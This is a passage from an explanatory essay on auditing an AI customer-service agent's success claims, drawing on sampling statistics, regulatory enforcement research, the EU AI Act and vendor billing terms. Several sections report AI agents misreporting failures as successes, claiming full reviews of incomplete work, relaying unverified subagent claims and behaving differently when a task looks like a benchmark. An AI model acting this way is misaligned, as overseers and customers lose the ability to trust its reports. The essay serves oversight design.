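7. Consequences. Staff correct every false claim they find. The vendor pays $25 for each false claim in the random sample and $1.25 for each one it withdraws before the draw. If a month's sample contains 30 or more false claims, the airline tightens its checks.
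8. Changes. The head of customer service may tighten the checks at any time. Only the compliance officer may relax them, after reading the latest audit results.
9. Lapse. The airline stops accepting unchecked claims when the model, its tools or the type of task changes, or when the agent behaves differently in tests and in live work.

The software assigns the category because an agent that chose its own could avoid checks by calling a $500 request a $30 one. The charge to the vendor is high because the audit rate is low. If the vendor earns $1 for each reported success and 5 percent of reports are audited, the $5 charge in the earlier contract would cost it an average of only 25 cents per false claim, so false claims would be profitable. A $25 charge costs it an average of $1.25, which is more than the $1 it earns.

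### What the audits reveal after a model update

Six months later, the vendor replaces the model without telling the airline. The new model succeeds as often as the old one but reports 70 percent of its failures as successes. The airline now receives 9,700 claims of success a month, of which 700, or 7.2 percent, are false.

Admitted failures fall from 600 to 300 a month, and the reported success rate rises from 94 to 97 percent. A model that had improved could produce the same figures. If it succeeded on 95 percent of requests and still misreported 40 percent of its failures, it would make 9,700 claims of success and admit 300 failures, but only 200 of the claims would be false. The airline needs the random sample to tell the two models apart. In 485 audits, staff should find about 10 false claims from the improved model and about 35 from the one that hides more failures.

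With a limit of 30, the airline has an 83 percent chance of detecting the worse model in the first month and a 97 percent chance by the end of the second. When nothing has changed, false alarms would come about once every 50 months. Lowering the limit to 27 would raise the chance of detection in the first month to 94 percent, but false alarms would come once every 13 or 14 months.

The airline can react sooner by watching the number of failures the agent admits. This falls from about 140 a week to about 70, far more than chance would explain. The fall is a good reason to audit an extra 485 claims from that week at once, since it doesn't show by itself whether the agent has improved. With the extra audit, the airline would probably know within two weeks. The policy should require this audit after any weekly fall of more than a third.

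The airline should check a larger sample of claims, perhaps 20 percent, to find out where the new errors are, but it needn't check them all. At an error rate of 7.2 percent, an unchecked $30 claim loses the airline $2.16 on average, still less than the $4 check. The update lowers the break-even loss from $94 to $55, but both categories stay on the same side of it. If 340 of the 700 false claims come from 1,000 group bookings, an unchecked group booking loses $10.20 on average, and staff should check them all. Only 4.1 percent of the other claims are then false, so the airline can go on accepting the cheap ones unchecked.

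Staff should also check claims made before the alarm. In laboratory tax experiments in 1993, Alm and colleagues compared auditing a cheater's past returns with auditing future ones. People complied less when only future returns were at risk, because they could cheat until an audit caught them and then report honestly for two rounds. Environmental regulators often can't check the past because nobody can measure last year's emissions today, but the airline can use its saved records.

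### Switching rules from factory inspection

Factories have standard rules for tightening and relaxing inspection. The best known are in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for buyers who sample each batch from a supplier. ISO (1999) describes the standard's purpose as using the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches to make suppliers maintain quality. The standard also covers records and administrative procedures. It needs a continuing series of batches, which an agent working every day provides.

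According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, buyers begin tightened inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. They return to normal inspection after five consecutive batches pass, and discontinue inspection if five batches fail during tightened inspection. Buyers can also move from normal to reduced inspection after a run of good results, but one failed batch ends reduced inspection. Pavithra and Vijayaraghavan (2025) explain in *Sampling Inspection Schemes with Switching Rules for Life Test* that tightened inspection generally means a larger sample or a lower tolerance for defects, and that smaller samples are a reward for suppliers that improve.

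These rules make it easy to tighten inspection and slow to relax it, which suits the airline too. Waiting for a second failure protects a supplier against bad luck, but if the airline treated each month as a batch, it would need at least two months to react to the update. So a single bad month is a better trigger for the airline.

The five-batch rule works well for deciding when to relax sampling. A 20 percent sample gives about 430 audits a week, nearly as many as the 5 percent sample gives in a month, so the airline can apply the limit of 30 to each week. It returns to the 5 percent sample after five consecutive weeks below the limit. An agent with a 7.2 percent error rate would stay below the limit in about three weeks out of ten, so its chance of passing any given five weeks is about 0.3 percent.

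Discontinuing inspection is harder to copy. A factory can refuse further batches and buy elsewhere. If the airline responded to five bad weeks by checking every claim, it would spend $4 per check to prevent a loss of $2.16. The threat makes sense only if the contract charges the vendor for the extra checks, or if the airline can switch to the old model or another vendor. Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software guide to the standard, sensibly requires that quality improve and the responsible authority approve before inspection restarts at the tightened level.

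Cutting the inspected sample from 5 percent to 2 percent would save the airline only about $1,130 a month. It would also widen the margin of error from 1.8 to 2.9 points and make a bad update harder to notice.

### Stricter inspection for past violators

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used a similar idea to explain why firms often complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. He argued that a regulator can get more compliance from the same fines by treating firms differently according to their records.

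Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out the model and tested it on 114 students at Purdue University. In one version, the numbers were as follows, in experimental dollars:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50 | $300 |
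| Cost of complying | $200 | $200 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the strict group | A complier has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group |

In the strict group, a violator expects to pay a $150 fine, which is less than the $200 cost of complying. The fine alone would therefore not make any firm comply. But a firm that complies also has a 45 percent chance each round of returning to the lenient group, where a violation costs only $10 in fines on average. The prospect of returning makes compliance worthwhile. Harrington called this extra incentive *leverage*.

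The firm's best strategy is to violate in the lenient group and comply in the strict one. It would then spend about 31 percent of its time in the strict group, and so comply about 31 percent of the time. The regulator would inspect it in about 29 percent of rounds. If the regulator instead spread those inspections evenly and charged $300 for every violation it found, the expected fine would be about $88 and the firm would never comply. With evenly spread inspections and the same fine, the regulator would have to inspect the firm in 67 percent of rounds to make it comply.

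The students' compliance changed in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. They complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient one. In a similar experiment by Clark and colleagues, the figures were 75 and 12 percent. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap between predicted and actual compliance by assuming that people choose more profitable options more often, but not always.

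Field evidence also suggests that escalation matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat air polluters heavily and can designate them high-priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimate that without this approach, pollution damages would be 164 percent higher for the same fines, or fines would have to be 519 percent higher to keep damages the same. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a model of how plants decide to invest. Eckert's study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, which Cason and Gangadharan cite, found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for the puzzle, which is that an agency may tolerate some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

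In Harrington's model, the violations happen in the lenient group. If false claims were profitable under the airline's normal 5 percent sample, the vendor could behave well during tightened periods and return to making false claims afterwards. This is another reason for the $25 charge, which makes false claims unprofitable on average under normal checks too.

The airline also needs a way to return from tightened checks to normal ones. Cason and Gangadharan describe a variant of the model with a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. This can greatly reduce violations, but if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm eventually joins that group and the regulator has to inspect all of them every round. The airline's limit gives a false alarm about once every four years, so a permanent penalty would eventually fall on a good agent.

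Regulators could do fewer inspections by choosing firms for the strict group at random and releasing them only after a clean inspection, as Friesen (2001) proposes in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. But under her scheme, regulators don't inspect firms in the lenient group. An airline that copied it would not measure the agent's ordinary work, so it could miss a bad update.

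Overseers can also run fewer audits when the vendor reports its own problems. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds, in a theoretical model, that the inspecting side does best by inspecting in regular cycles and suspending them while the other party admits that it is not complying. If the vendor warns that its new model mishandles group bookings, the airline doesn't need audits to confirm it. The airline can have staff take over those bookings and resume audits when the vendor says it has fixed the fault.

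### When permission lapses

Past audits are a poor guide to a new model, even one from the same family. Smyth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports on similar shares of their incomplete file reviews, but Terra explicitly claimed a full review in 34 percent of those reviews and Sol in 58 percent. An overseer switching from Terra to Sol would see a large increase in misleading reports if they counted only explicit claims, but little change if they also counted silent omissions.

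When the vendor announces an update, staff can check every claim for the first day and a half. This gives about 485 results, as many as a month of ordinary sampling, and the same limit of 30 applies. Checking every claim is about five times the usual daily workload, so the contract should require notice of updates. The software should record the model version with every claim in case the vendor forgets to give notice. Such a short period may not include every kind of request, so staff still need the ordinary sample afterwards.

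New tools can let an agent make new kinds of false claim. An agent that can delegate to subagents, for example, can misreport their work as well as its own. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Models also differ in how often they delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs without being told to, while Opus 5 seems to delegate only when asked.

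For a new type of task, the airline has no error rate to put into the acceptance rule. If an error would cost $30, accepting claims is worthwhile when fewer than 13.3 percent are false. The airline can be 95 percent confident of this if it audits 56 random claims and finds no more than three false ones. The audits cost $224. An agent with a 4.3 percent error rate would pass nearly four times out of five, so a short probation is cheap for low-stakes work. If an error would cost $500, the rate has to be below 0.8 percent, and the airline would need 373 audits with no false claims to have the same confidence.

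The agent may also behave differently when it expects an audit, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when a prompt called its task a benchmark. Staff can prevent this for live claims by drawing the sample after the agent reports, but the agent may still recognise test bookings. Four false claims in 400 test bookings, against 17 in 400 live ones, would be hard to attribute to chance. The tests might be easier, so staff should rerun some old live requests as tests. If the gap remains, any permission based on test results should lapse, and the airline should judge the agent only on audits of live work.

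### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets many providers of high-risk AI certify their own systems. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of systems for uses such as hiring or education assess their own compliance, a procedure called *internal control*. Providers of high-risk biometric systems can use internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, an authorised outside organisation, called a *notified body*, must assess the system. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the existing assessment for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

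Amendments in 2026 postponed these rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. If the others are still missing when the rules take effect, more biometric systems will need assessment by a notified body. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and the amendments mostly cosmetic, and argues that they only bought the EU time.

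Like the airline's rule, the Act requires providers to make a defined claim in writing and requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to the system. Under internal control, however, nobody outside the company has to check the claim before the product goes on sale, and the procedure includes no random sample of the system's work. A conformity assessment concerns the system's design, documentation and controls, so a compliant system can still falsely tell a customer that it made a booking. An ordinary airline booking agent would probably not count as high-risk.

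### The White House accord's auditors

Six leading AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on the companies' models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

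*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to form the internal team and hire the auditor. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. No deadline requires the auditors to finish anything. They will have to start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

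The accord is stronger than internal control under the EU Act in one respect, because every signatory promises an outside check. But each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. McAllister (2012) argues in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* that such systems need government rules on who may verify, how companies choose a verifier, and how verifiers work. She cites the EU's carbon market, where companies hire accredited verifiers to check their emissions reports. A verifier there treats an error as material only if it exceeds 2 or 5 percent, depending on the type of company. The accord's published deadlines include no rules of this kind. Randomly rechecking the auditors' findings and setting a fixed point at which a failed control stops a deployment would bring the accord much closer to the airline's rule.

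### Billing for each resolved case

Some customer-service vendors charge for each case their AI agent resolves, so their contracts deal directly with success claims. Intercom's *Fin pricing* gives the terms for its agent, Fin. A case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or leaves the conversation without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution".

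The customer therefore decides whether the case is resolved, often by saying nothing. This works reasonably well when the customer can judge the answer immediately, such as how to reset a password. But the $686 refund that an agent reported and never sent would have counted as an assumed resolution. Even a confirmation may prove little, because Intercom counts a reply such as "Ok thanks" as confirmation.

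Some of Intercom's customers object to the assumption. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest argued that when a human colleague follows up in the same chat, the case evidently wasn't solved. Intercom replied that it had been wrong to tell an event audience that such a follow-up would stop the case from counting as resolved.

Intercom also bills for some cases that Fin doesn't finish. If a company sets up a procedure that ends with a handoff to its staff, Intercom charges a fee when Fin completes the steps before the handoff. Intercom says payment disputes and subscription changes often need a person because the company's policy requires one. Intercom doesn't charge for calls to Fin's voice service if the caller asks for a person. The airline should pay less for handoffs than for resolutions. It should also count them separately, because a total of billed outcomes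 doesn't show how many customers got what they asked for.

These terms provide a written definition of success and some evidence from outside the agent. But the definition doesn't depend on any record of what happened to the customer's booking or money, and the terms don't call for a random sample. An airline that pays per resolution can add both by looking up the bookings for a random 5 percent of the assumed and confirmed resolutions each week. It can also negotiate a charge for the false ones. If 400 claims a month were false, the airline would pay an extra $400 in fees at $1 a resolution, but the errors behind them would cost it $12,000 at $30 each.
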